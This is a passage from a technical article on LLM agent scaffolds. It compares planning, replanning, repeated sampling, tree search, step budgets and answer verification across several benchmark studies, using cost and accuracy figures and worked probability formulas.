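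Gemini did best with planner-then-executor, answering 86.0% of Level 2 questions correctly at $0.23 per correct answer. This was the most accurate and the cheapest combination at that level. Sonnet with planner-actor-rater was the most expensive, at $1.20 per correct answer. These costs are estimates from logged tokens and list prices, and they differ from the actual bills.

Haiku's accuracy on Level 1 was 22.6% with planner-then-executor when lost runs count as wrong, about half its score with either of the other scaffolds. This may be because the executor was instructed to follow a plan that Haiku had written without tools and that was never revised. With planner-actor-rater, which allows revision, Haiku did at least as well as with ReAct.

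The models also did less work per question with the planning scaffolds. On Level 2, the five models averaged 22.0 tool calls, about 4,800 written tokens and 151 seconds with ReAct. They averaged 8.8 calls, about 3,100 tokens and 115 seconds with planner-actor-rater, and 6.4 calls, about 2,900 tokens and 93 seconds with planner-then-executor. After a tool error, they still reached the right answer in 38% of runs with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor.

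Higher accuracy with fewer resources would meet the standard for a real gain if the systems had used the same tools. However, the ReAct agent operated a web browser page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a text editor and a search tool, often the model provider's own. Browsing can take several calls where a search takes one, so the browser may account for some of the ReAct agent's 22.0 calls and some of its wrong answers. Only the two planning scaffolds had equal tools, and comparing them can't show whether planning is better than not planning.

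Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, although the registered design had it on. With reasoning on, a model can plan before its first action even in a plain loop. The written plan may have made up for the loss of this planning, in which case the test overstates the written plan's value.

Finally, 348 runs didn't finish, all of them with Anthropic's models. In 314 of these, Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software kit couldn't read, or the run ended on the underlying error. These errors occurred mostly with the planning scaffolds on Level 2. Excluding those runs raises the planning scaffolds' scores and may remove difficult questions, because the fault arose after a run had grown long enough for the software to clear earlier web addresses from the context. If every lost run counts as wrong, Opus scores 69.8% with planner-actor-rater,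 still 14 points above ReAct.

Several predictions failed. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but on Level 2 Opus depended on it more than any other model. Planner-actor-rater was expected to beat ReAct on Level 2, but it clearly did so only for the Claude models. Planner-then-executor was expected to have a particular advantage on questions with an attached document. Of ten combinations of model and level, one supported this, four contradicted it and five were unclear, and the one supporting result disappeared when the faulty runs were excluded. Only 16 questions had attached documents. On the ten from Level 2, Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct, so a plan could not have raised their scores.

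### Four subtasks in twelve steps

A much smaller test from September 2026 found the opposite. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, questions that require four linked facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. It compared five scaffolds that combined a planner with different checks on the plan and the answer. Among the scaffolds with checks, one of the 12 runs that executed a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that treated the question as a single task. The planned runs also took longer, averaging 15.6 steps against 10.9.

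One reason was the limit on steps, which was normally 12, though a retry could add more. Dividing 12 steps among four subtasks left three for each, just enough to search, read a paragraph and report the result. An agent whose first query failed had no steps left to rephrase it. If each first query succeeds two times in three, for example, all four succeed (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of the time. An agent without a plan can spend six steps on a hard part of the question and two on an easy one.

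Errors also carried over from one subtask to the next. One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who, sailing for England, explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The second subtask was to find the navigator father of a person associated with that region, and the agent returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The third was to identify who explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, but that result was a person, and the agent returned James Cook. The fourth never produced an answer. Each result was a well-formed name from a real paragraph, so every automatic check passed.

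The 1-in-12 and 12-in-15 figures are weak evidence about planning in general. The 27 runs are far from independent, because the agents attempted the same five questions repeatedly at a temperature of zero. Afoud and Wu say that the second pass reproduced the first exactly for the main scaffold with a planner. That is hard to reconcile with that scaffold's total of one correct run in ten, since two identical passes would give an even number of correct runs.

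Afoud and Wu also did not assign plans at random. In one scaffold, a model reviewed each plan before execution and rejected all five, so those runs went ahead without a plan and count as unplanned. The planned and unplanned runs therefore differ in their checks as well as in planning. The closest comparison is between two scaffolds that differ only in the planner and its checks, which got one and eight runs right out of ten. The gap is large, but it comes from only five questions, one weak model and one step limit. Plain ReAct got none of ten runs right, with or without a planner. In informal runs with larger models, however, they found that a planner helped the plain agent.

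The step-budget problem is easier to avoid than the small sample. A scaffold can let subtasks share one pool of steps, or allow more steps when it adds a planner. In Starace's planner-then-executor design, the executor read the plan as a list, and each item did not have its own small step limit.

### Learning when to plan

An agent doesn't have to choose between planning once and planning at every step. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, argue that an agent should write a new plan only if the expected improvement exceeds

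C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first two terms are the tokens and the delay. The third is the harm from changing course too often, which they model as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. This harm is small if the plans are excellent, even when the agent plans frequently. The benefit of a new plan grows as the old one goes out of date, a process they call plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date faster than general ones.

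One study tested Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like puzzle where the agent sees only nearby points. The agent planned at every step, at fixed intervals or never. In both games, planning at every step used the most tokens but did worse than planning at intermediate frequencies, which gave the best results. In the puzzle, the agents that planned at every step also doubled back the most. Prompting the models to plan only when necessary didn't work well, because they tended to plan either always or never.

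Training worked better. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 games played by the larger model, with plans at varying intervals, and then used reinforcement learning. The agent scored 0.387 in Crafter, against 0.379 for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. That comparison mostly shows the value of training, since only the small model had practiced the game. But the plans seem to have helped too, because the agent also beat an 8-billion-parameter model that went through the same two stages on the same actions with the plans removed.

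Without the first stage, the model that could plan did worse than the one that could not. *HiPER* (2026) reports a similar pattern with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before training, changing its prompt from ReAct to plan-and-execute lowered its success rate on ALFWorld from 8.3% to 2.9%. After reinforcement learning, the plan-and-execute version was ahead by 4.4 or 13.1 points, depending on the training method.

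Training may reduce an agent's need for written plans. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized an agent during training for each token of a plan, it planned less often and more briefly, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had learned to make the same choices without writing them down. Written plans were still useful for people who wanted to direct the agent. When a person wrote the plans, it found diamonds, the final goal in Crafter, which it never did on its own.

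### Replanning only after a surprise

A scaffold can detect a stale plan by comparing what happens with what the model expected, instead of relying on a model trained to judge this. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, November 2026), the model writes up to five actions in one call, with a short prediction of the result of each. The scaffold carries out the first action and compares the result with the prediction. If they match, it goes on to the next action without calling the model. If not, it discards the remaining actions and asks the model for new ones.

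For text, a small program turns the two sentences into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. For images, a model compares the picture with the prediction. When an action's result is impossible to predict, such as what an agent will see when it looks around a room, the scaffold carries out the action without a prediction and discards any later actions that should have depended on the result.

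The team compared this with ReAct and with a version that runs the whole batch without checks. Scores are out of 100. Token use is weighted by price and given relative to ReAct, which is set to 1.

| Method | ALFWorld: score | Tokens | ScienceWorld: score | Tokens | EB-Habitat: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one action per call | 88.8 | 1.00 | 89.4 | 1.00 | 66.9 | 1.00 |
| Batches without checks | 83.6 | 0.57 | 82.6 | 0.41 | 56.6 | 0.38 |
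| Batches with predictions and checks | 88.6 | 0.65 | 88.9 | 0.69 | 67.8 | 0.71 |

ScienceWorld is a text game with simple experiments, and EB-Habitat is a simulated household that the agent sees through images. In all three environments, checking performed nearly as well as ReAct and used 29% to 35% fewer weighted tokens. Over 28 paired comparisons, including some with more elaborate planners, the average difference in score from ReAct was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.43.

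Unchecked batches use even fewer resources. In EB-Habitat, one checked attempt uses nearly as many resources as two unchecked attempts, but a second attempt helps only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded and the first did no lasting damage.

In one ScienceWorld run, the agent tried to put a glass cup into a closed oven. Without checks, it went on to turn on the empty oven, wait and inspect the result, whereas with checks it stopped after the failure became clear and planned again. Replanning only when the game reports an error took less compute but was 3.7 points less accurate on ALFWorld and 5.2 points less accurate on ScienceWorld with the models in that comparison.

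The savings depend on which actions get a prediction. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on ALFWorld, ReAct used 3.79 million weighted tokens and the new method used 2.45 million, for the same score. When the model had to predict the result of every action, including looking around, it used 3.96 million, more than ReAct. Caching increased the savings for two Qwen models that reason before each call, although it often reduces a module's savings. The method's weighted token use fell from 70% to 65% of ReAct's for one model and from 59% to 53% for the other, because most of the savings came from reasoning less often, and caching doesn't lower the weight of reasoning tokens.

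A correct prediction doesn't mean the plan is good. An agent that puts a mug in the wrong cupboard may get exactly the result it expected, so the check passes. The check also comes after the action, so it can't prevent an irreversible mistake.

*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. Its agent starts with a list of milestones and gets a further hint only after an invalid action or when it is stuck. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 99.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 94.3% for HiPlan, which gives a hint at every step. On WebShop, M-Plan scored 56.5% and HiPlan 39.5%. M-Plan also stores lessons from earlier tasks and refines them after each run, so the gain can't be attributed to hint timing alone.

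## Is it better to take more steps, make more attempts or search a tree of options?

More attempts are usually the best use of spare compute when a reliable, low-compute test can identify a correct one. Tree search needs a scorer that can rate unfinished work and actions that the agent can undo, and without them it has often done no better than repeated sampling. More steps help an agent that would otherwise run out, but many agents stop well before their limit.

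### What five attempts can achieve

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in one attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If k attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of k = 5 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Ten attempts would raise it to 89%. If p is only 0.01, five attempts give a 5% chance, and it takes 69 to reach 50%.

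The formula gives an upper limit, because it counts a task as solved even if nobody can tell which of the five attempts is right. Picking one at random would bring the success rate back to 20%.

Real agents also tend to fall below the formula when p is an average over a benchmark. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the others. Its average is still 20%, but five attempts solve only 46% of tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. The attempts are correlated because a failure suggests that the task is hard and that the next attempt will fail too. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) handles this by applying the formula to each task separately and averaging the results. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that this average never exceeds the formula's result for the average p.

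According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), if a benchmark has enough tasks with very low success chances, the share of unsolved tasks falls slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, k. If it falls as 1/√k, for example, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

### When a majority vote finds the right answer

Majority voting returns the most common answer and needs no verifier. With only two possible answers, a vote over five attempts raises a 60% success rate to 68% but lowers a 40% one to 32%. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, because wrong attempts often give different answers. But if 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

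Bay and Yearick measured this with 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%, compared with about 27% for a single attempt. The vote hardly improved after 64 attempts. The right answer got more than half the votes on just 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the wrong votes were split among different answers.

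Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Five agents can agree on a number, but they will probably write five different repairs for the same bug. The scaffold then needs a test suite or a judge, whose mistakes limit the result. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that four runs of a web agent beat one by more than 20 points, but it counts a task as solved if a model judge accepts any of the four. That score is an upper limit, and to reach it a user would need a way of choosing among the runs that is as good as the judge.

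### How tree search works

Repeated sampling starts from the beginning each time, while tree search builds on partial work. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested tree search with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

In the first step, the model proposes several equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates whether each resulting set of numbers can make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold collects three ratings for each candidate, keeps the best five and asks the model to continue from those. After three steps, only one number is left. The search calls the model for proposals up to 11 times, once in the first step and five times in each of the other two. If each call produced eight candidates, the model would also write 264 ratings.

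| Method with GPT-4 | Games solved (%) | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | 4 | |
| Majority vote over 100 attempts | 9 | |
| Best of 100 attempts | 49 | $0.47 |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per step | 45 | |
| Tree search, keeping five | 74 | $0.74 |

About 60% of the single attempts had already failed after the first equation. Tree search can discard such a start before building on it.

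The best-of-100 figure assumes a perfect checker, which favors repeated sampling in this respect. Tree search cost 57% more, enough to pay for about 157 attempts. If failures kept falling at the same rate as between one attempt and 100, 157 attempts would solve about 52% of the games, far below 74%. However, the reported costs are uncertain, because at the token prices that fit the best-of-100 row, the tokens reported for tree search would cost only $0.37.

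The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well because it has three short steps and a model can often detect when the remaining numbers can't make 24. On GSM8K's school word problems, tree search raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to agents that use tools. Its system, LATS, samples several possible actions from one point in the task, carries them out and has the model score the results. It follows the most promising branch to an answer, then uses the outcome to update the average score of every step on that branch. After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong and reads it on later attempts.

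To choose where to continue, LATS picks the step s with the highest value of

V(s) + w · √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

where V is the step's average score, N counts visits and w sets how much the search favors neglected options. In the Norway task, suppose the agent has tried a web search four times, with an average score of 0.7, and a United Nations table once, with a score of 0.3. If the step before them has ten visits and w is 1, the web search gets 0.7 + 0.76 = 1.46 and the table gets 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82, so the agent tries the table next. If that attempt fails and scores 0, the table's average falls to 0.15.

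On 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% correctly, using up to 50 runs with five candidates per step. ReAct scored 32% with a single run, 38% with the best of 50 and 42% with the best of 250. If every question had a 32% chance of success, 50 attempts would almost certainly solve all of them, so ReAct's attempts must have mostly succeeded or failed on the same questions. Successful LATS searches used an average of 173,290 tokens and 67 tree nodes. With one call to generate each node and one to score it, that is about 134 model calls.

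This is a large gain over many attempts, but the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was correct, which a real user can't provide. On WebShop, LATS completed 38% of 50 tasks and the best of 30 ReAct runs completed 32%, a difference of three tasks. In the programming tests by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, simple retrying did about as well as LATS for far less money.

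### How accurate the scorer has to be

Tree search depends on its scorer more than repeated sampling does, because it uses the scores before the work is finished. If a search keeps one option at each of four steps and the scorer picks a good one 90% of the time, the search stays on a good path only 66% of the time.

Chen, White and colleagues tested this on database queries and school mathematics in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024). They compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes five complete programs and the scaffold returns the one with the highest score. They first simulated scorers of different quality by comparing programs with the known answer and reversing some of the scores. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was 80% accurate or less, and did better only at about 90%.

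They then used real models as scorers and also gave them each program's output. The table gives the share of correct queries on two database benchmarks.

| Scorer (% correct) | Spider: re-ranking | Spider: tree search | Bird: re-ranking | Bird: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 21.7 |
| Perfect scorer | 71.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

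Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On Bird, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question, while re-ranking took 16 to 24. In the same time, re-ranking could have chosen among dozens of programs instead of five, so a time-matched comparison might have been even worse for tree search.

These models are now old, but the problem with scorers persisted. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used a scorer trained to judge steps in mathematical reasoning, and tree search still did no better than picking the best of several complete answers. The scorer became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

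A larger budget can make tree search worse. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K leveled off and then fell as a standard search received more tokens, but it kept rising with a method that repeatedly drops the weaker half of the candidates. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) shows two ways to waste a budget of 20,000 tokens. One search was still opening new branches near the end, with few tokens left to finish them, and another went deep early and risked settling on a poor answer.

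### Reasoning models and matched budgets

Reasoning models already explore alternatives in the text they write before answering. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) recovered these searches from models playing a game. GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. To be useful, an external tree therefore has to improve on the search a model can do within a single call.

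Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks and counted every model call, including those that choose between answers. In programming, making two attempts and using the example tests to choose between them raised accuracy by 6.2 points, with 31 gains and no losses. Making three attempts and having the same model choose between them lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, mainly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Using the example tests to choose from those same three programs raised accuracy by 6.8 points.

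Extra attempts were not always worth the cost. They raised GLM-5's programming score from 66% to 81% and doubled its cost to $0.21 per task, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99% in one attempt for about a cent. In mathematics, three attempts by Flash plus a judge scored 87% for $0.18, while one attempt by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% for $0.10. At Flash's off-peak price, however, its three attempts cost slightly less than Opus.

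The results were worse for tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, where actions could not be undone. The models drafted two or four plans, chose one and carried it out. Average accuracy fell by more than four points, but much of the loss came from models that failed to produce a usable plan or choice. Flash, which handled the format better, went from solving 78 of 160 tasks to solving 82 with two plans and 81 with four. When it instead reviewed its progress after every two steps, it solved only 55.

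Tree search does better in some recent tests where it leads the agent to different evidence. *TreeFlex* (2026) lets an agent move around its own tree of searches. On hard questions it scored 13.4%, against 3.9% for ReAct. ReAct averaged fewer than four searches even on these questions, while *TreeFlex* averaged about 30. A single *TreeFlex* run was still more accurate than repeated ReAct runs with a similar number of retrieval calls, because the repeated runs mostly found the same evidence.

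*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a research agent called Arbor that keeps a tree of competing hypotheses and tests each one separately. It used 20 to 43 million tokens per task, comparable to agents that followed a single line of work, and made larger gains on most tasks. Arbor can measure each branch directly by running experiments, which is far more informative than a model's guess about an unfinished proof. The comparison would unfairly favor Arbor if it used the final test to decide which changes to keep.

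### Where extra steps stop paying

A higher limit on steps helps little if the agent stops early. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches and 100 page visits for each question in BrowseComp, a difficult web-research benchmark. It averaged only 14 searches and one or two page visits. Raising both limits from 10 to 100 increased accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agent usually stopped because it had concluded that it had an answer or was stuck.

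The team then added a Budget Tracker, a short message after every tool result that gives the number of calls used and remaining. It also gives the model advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget. Across three models and three benchmarks, this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points at the same limit. With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8% and cost 6.8 cents per question. The plain agent with a limit of 100 had about the same accuracy and cost 9.9 cents per question.

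The effect was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing software bugs. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised the success rate from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost. Without the tracker, the agent needed a limit of 60 calls to reach 53.2%, and that cost more. Under the limit of 50, it averaged 46 calls, so many runs probably ended before it had submitted a repair. A warning that calls are running out lets the agent finish in time, which may explain much of the gain.

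When the team told the plain agent to keep searching after it proposed an answer, accuracy rose for a while and then leveled off. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar plateau across ten leading models, and also found that the difficulty of choosing the right attempt limited the benefit of making more of them. Stopping a run that is likely to fail can therefore be more useful than raising its limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate how much more budget they would need and raise an alert when success looked unlikely. Stopping early saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. Stronger agents were only slightly better at these estimates.

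A scaffold can also end a run when starting a new one would be more useful than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) estimates the gain from each further token to find the best balance between longer sessions and more sessions. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks within 10 steps, 45% within 20 and 50% within 40. The table shows the chance that at least one run succeeds if runs are independent. It uses the token counts from the earlier example (2,000 at the start and 500 more per step).

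| Length of each run | Same total steps (40) | Same tokens read (470,000) | Same input cost, with cached text at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 59% (4 runs) | 91% (11 runs) | 74% (6 runs) |
| 20 steps | 70% (2 runs) | 83% (3 runs) | 70% (2 runs) |
| 40 steps | 50% (1 run) | 50% (1 run) | 50% (1 run) |

Short runs do best when the budget is measured in tokens, because the model rereads so much text in a long run. They lose much of that advantage if every task that fails in 10 steps needs more than 10, because more short runs on those tasks will also fail.

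### Undoing actions, waiting and choosing

LATS can return to an earlier point in a text-only task by restoring the old text. On a website, that doesn't undo the agent's actions, which may have included filling in a form, changing a shopping basket or sending a message. *WebOperator* (2025) returns to the nearest page it can open by URL and repeats the clicks from there to the earlier point. It does this in a second browser tab so that a failed return doesn't disturb the first. This method can't reverse an action such as a payment. Repeated sampling has the same problem unless each attempt gets its own copy of the environment.

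The three options also differ in delay. Independent attempts can run in parallel, but a tree search has to wait for scores before it can choose the next step.

| Condition | More steps | More attempts | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success chance per attempt | Low because runs reach their limit | Moderate on most tasks | Low because early mistakes ruin the rest |
| Scorer | The agent can tell when to stop | A good test of finished answers, or a right answer that wins the vote | Accurate on unfinished work |
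| Reversibility | Not required | A fresh copy for each attempt | A way back to earlier steps |
| Delay | Grows with every step | About one run, in parallel | Grows with every round of scoring |

A coding agent with a good test suite can easily make several attempts, each in its own copy of the code. An agent that books flights can compare many itineraries but should pay only once, so its spare compute is better used to check dates and prices before it pays.

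## When does checking the work help?

Checking helps most when the verifier has information that the model lacked when it wrote the answer, such as the result of running a program. A model that only rereads its own draft often leaves its mistakes in place and sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one. Even good verifiers usually accept some wrong answers, which limits accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes.

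### Where a verifier gets its information

| Verifier | What it adds | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite or proof checker | The result of running the program, or a check of every logical step | The tests miss a case, or the formal statement isn't the intended one |
| Simulator or retrieved evidence | A predicted outcome, or a text from outside the model | The simulation is inaccurate, or the document is wrong or out of date |
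| Trained scoring model | Patterns from many graded answers | A wrong answer looks like the right ones from training |
| Another language model | A second reading by a model with different training | It shares the first model's misconceptions |
| The same model (self-critique) | Another pass over the same text | It repeats its own mistake |

The information at the top of the table depends least on the model's existing conclusions. Suppose that in the Norway task the model looked up Oslo's population instead of Norway's. Code that repeats the division would miss the error, because the division is correct. A second source for Norway's population would reveal it. The model might also catch the error on rereading, but whatever led it to accept the figure the first time is still in the context window.

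In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, for example, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate websites for training web agents. In one online shop, the "Add to cart" button changed the page but put nothing in the cart. A program that reads the shop's database can detect this at once. A language model that judged agents' progress from the page alone overrated runs whose pages looked right but whose database entries were wrong.

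A second language model is only a partly independent check, because different models can accept the same wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If each judge accepted half of all wrong answers and the judges' mistakes were unrelated, only 14% would be accepted by that many.

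A scaffold can use a verifier at three points. One option is to check every step, which can catch an error before the agent builds on it, but each check adds computation and another chance of a false alarm. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct steps will reject at least one step in about 65% of ten-step runs with no mistakes. Frequent review can also lower the success rate, as it did for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the app tests by Yang, Li and colleagues.

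The scaffold can instead check the work once, before returning the answer, and send it back if it is rejected, as the rater did in Starace's GAIA comparison. It can also check several finished attempts and return one that passes, as WebGPT did with its reward model. These uses are closely related, because an agent that starts over after every rejection is making repeated attempts until one passes.

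### The ceiling on accepted answers

Suppose a share p of attempts is right, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, its false acceptance rate. Out of all attempts, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right (p = 0.2), and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of the wrong ones (f = 0.1). The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. Lowering f to 0.01 raises this share to 0.96, while raising t to 1 with f still at 0.1 raises it only to 0.71. It is therefore usually more useful to make a verifier accept fewer wrong answers than to make it accept more right ones.

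The result also depends on how hard the task is. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 9 in the first case. If one attempt in 100 is right, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, so an accepted answer is right only about 8% of the time.

More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but each one that passes has the same chance of being right. If the scaffold returns the first accepted answer out of at most N attempts, Iyengar's formula gives the chance of a right one as

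(pt / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the first factor is the upper limit. The table uses p = 0.2 and t = 0.9.

| Attempts allowed | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 54% | 62% | 63% |
| 10 | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| 20 | 69% | 94% | 98% |
| No limit | 69% | 96% | 100% |

With five attempts, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers is almost as good as one that accepts none. Iyengar proves that the loss from accepting wrong answers is at most the number of attempts times the fraction of wrong answers accepted, so a small error rate matters little until the number of attempts is large.

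Real benchmarks mix easy and impossible tasks, which can make extra attempts harmful. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, and its checker accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). With one attempt, the scaffold returns a right answer on 18% of tasks and a wrong one on 8%. With three attempts, these rates rise to 34% and 19%, and with ten, to 43% and 40%. On the impossible tasks, more attempts can only produce wrong answers that pass the check. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, three attempts are best even if compute is free.

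In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and then tested the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests. When accepting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because an accepted program was too likely to have a bug that the original tests had missed.

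The same experiment showed that weaker models can't always catch up by trying more often. Their accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often than those of stronger models. For several models, even an accepted program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. No number of attempts can close that gap unless the tests improve. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any pair of models and any imperfect verifier.

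The accuracy of majority voting also levels off. Iyengar reports that on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, voting among attempts by Llama-3-8B stayed near 43%, even though at least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems.

### The dispute over self-critique

Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) and Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) reported that models improved their work by commenting on it, but the two methods used different feedback. In Reflexion, an evaluator first judges the attempt, for example by running tests. The model then writes a note about what went wrong and reads it on the next attempt. In Self-Refine, the same model comments on its own draft and revises it.

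In *ParamMem*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-ran Reflexion for up to five rounds, using visible or model-written tests as feedback and hidden tests for the final score. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 59.15% to 76.22% on HumanEval, and Mistral-7B from 32.93% to 51.22%. But the prompts used 9.29 and 28.54 times as many tokens, respectively, as a single attempt. The comparison also doesn't show what plain retries with the same tests would have achieved. In the experiments by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier, retrying did about as well as Reflexion for less money.

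Reflexion's notes are often repetitive. Yao, Chen and colleagues found that versions of Reflexion with more varied notes tended to score higher. The correlation between variety and score averaged 0.76 across five benchmarks, although they compared only three methods. Some of Reflexion's benefit may therefore come from making the next attempt different, which repeated sampling can do without notes.

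Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback such as tests or known answers, and the models frequently failed to improve, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that self-critique could worsen answers to puzzles and planning problems, while feedback from a correct outside checker helped.

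These findings don't contradict Reflexion, because its evaluator supplied the information that Huang and colleagues removed. They conflict with a broad reading of Self-Refine, in which any model can improve any answer by reconsidering it. A model may be able to make a paragraph clearer by rereading it but not to find an error in a proof. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* likewise argues that the effect depends on the task.

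Some arithmetic shows why revision so often backfires. If a share p of first answers is right, revision spoils a share h of the right ones and repairs a share g of the wrong ones, accuracy afterward is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

Revision improves accuracy only if (1 − p)g is greater than ph, where p is the share of answers that were right before revision, g is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one, so if it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, its accuracy stays the same. As models improve, they have to change their answers less readily for self-critique to keep helping.

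Reasoning models can still gain from revising their answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Phi-4-reasoning's score from 74.00% to 78.32% on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The model must have corrected at least 16.6% of its wrong answers, and more if it also made right answers wrong. This is one model on one benchmark, and the tokens used for revision could have gone to another attempt.

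The programming experiments by Yang, Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, give a more direct comparison. Using the example tests to choose among three programs gave higher accuracy than a single attempt, but letting the model that wrote the programs choose among the same three gave lower accuracy than a single attempt, mainly because the model did not always return a usable choice.

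Developers can also train a model to correct itself. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* describes two methods that do this with reinforcement learning, SCoRe and S²R. Because this training changes the model, the results provide little evidence about whether a self-critique module will help a model that hasn't been trained this way.

### Solving or checking?

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can use as many tokens as another attempt at the task. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) gives the cost of checking N solutions M times each as

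N(1 + M)

long pieces of text. If every check is as long as a solution, one solution with 32 checks costs as much as 33 solutions without any.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared using compute to generate more solutions with using it to check them. Llama-3.1-8B solved MATH problems, and a verifier trained to reason in writing checked each solution 32 times. At low budgets, a majority vote over unchecked solutions was more accurate. The checked system needed eight times as much compute to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Voting had stopped improving by then, so checking was a sensible use of a very large budget.

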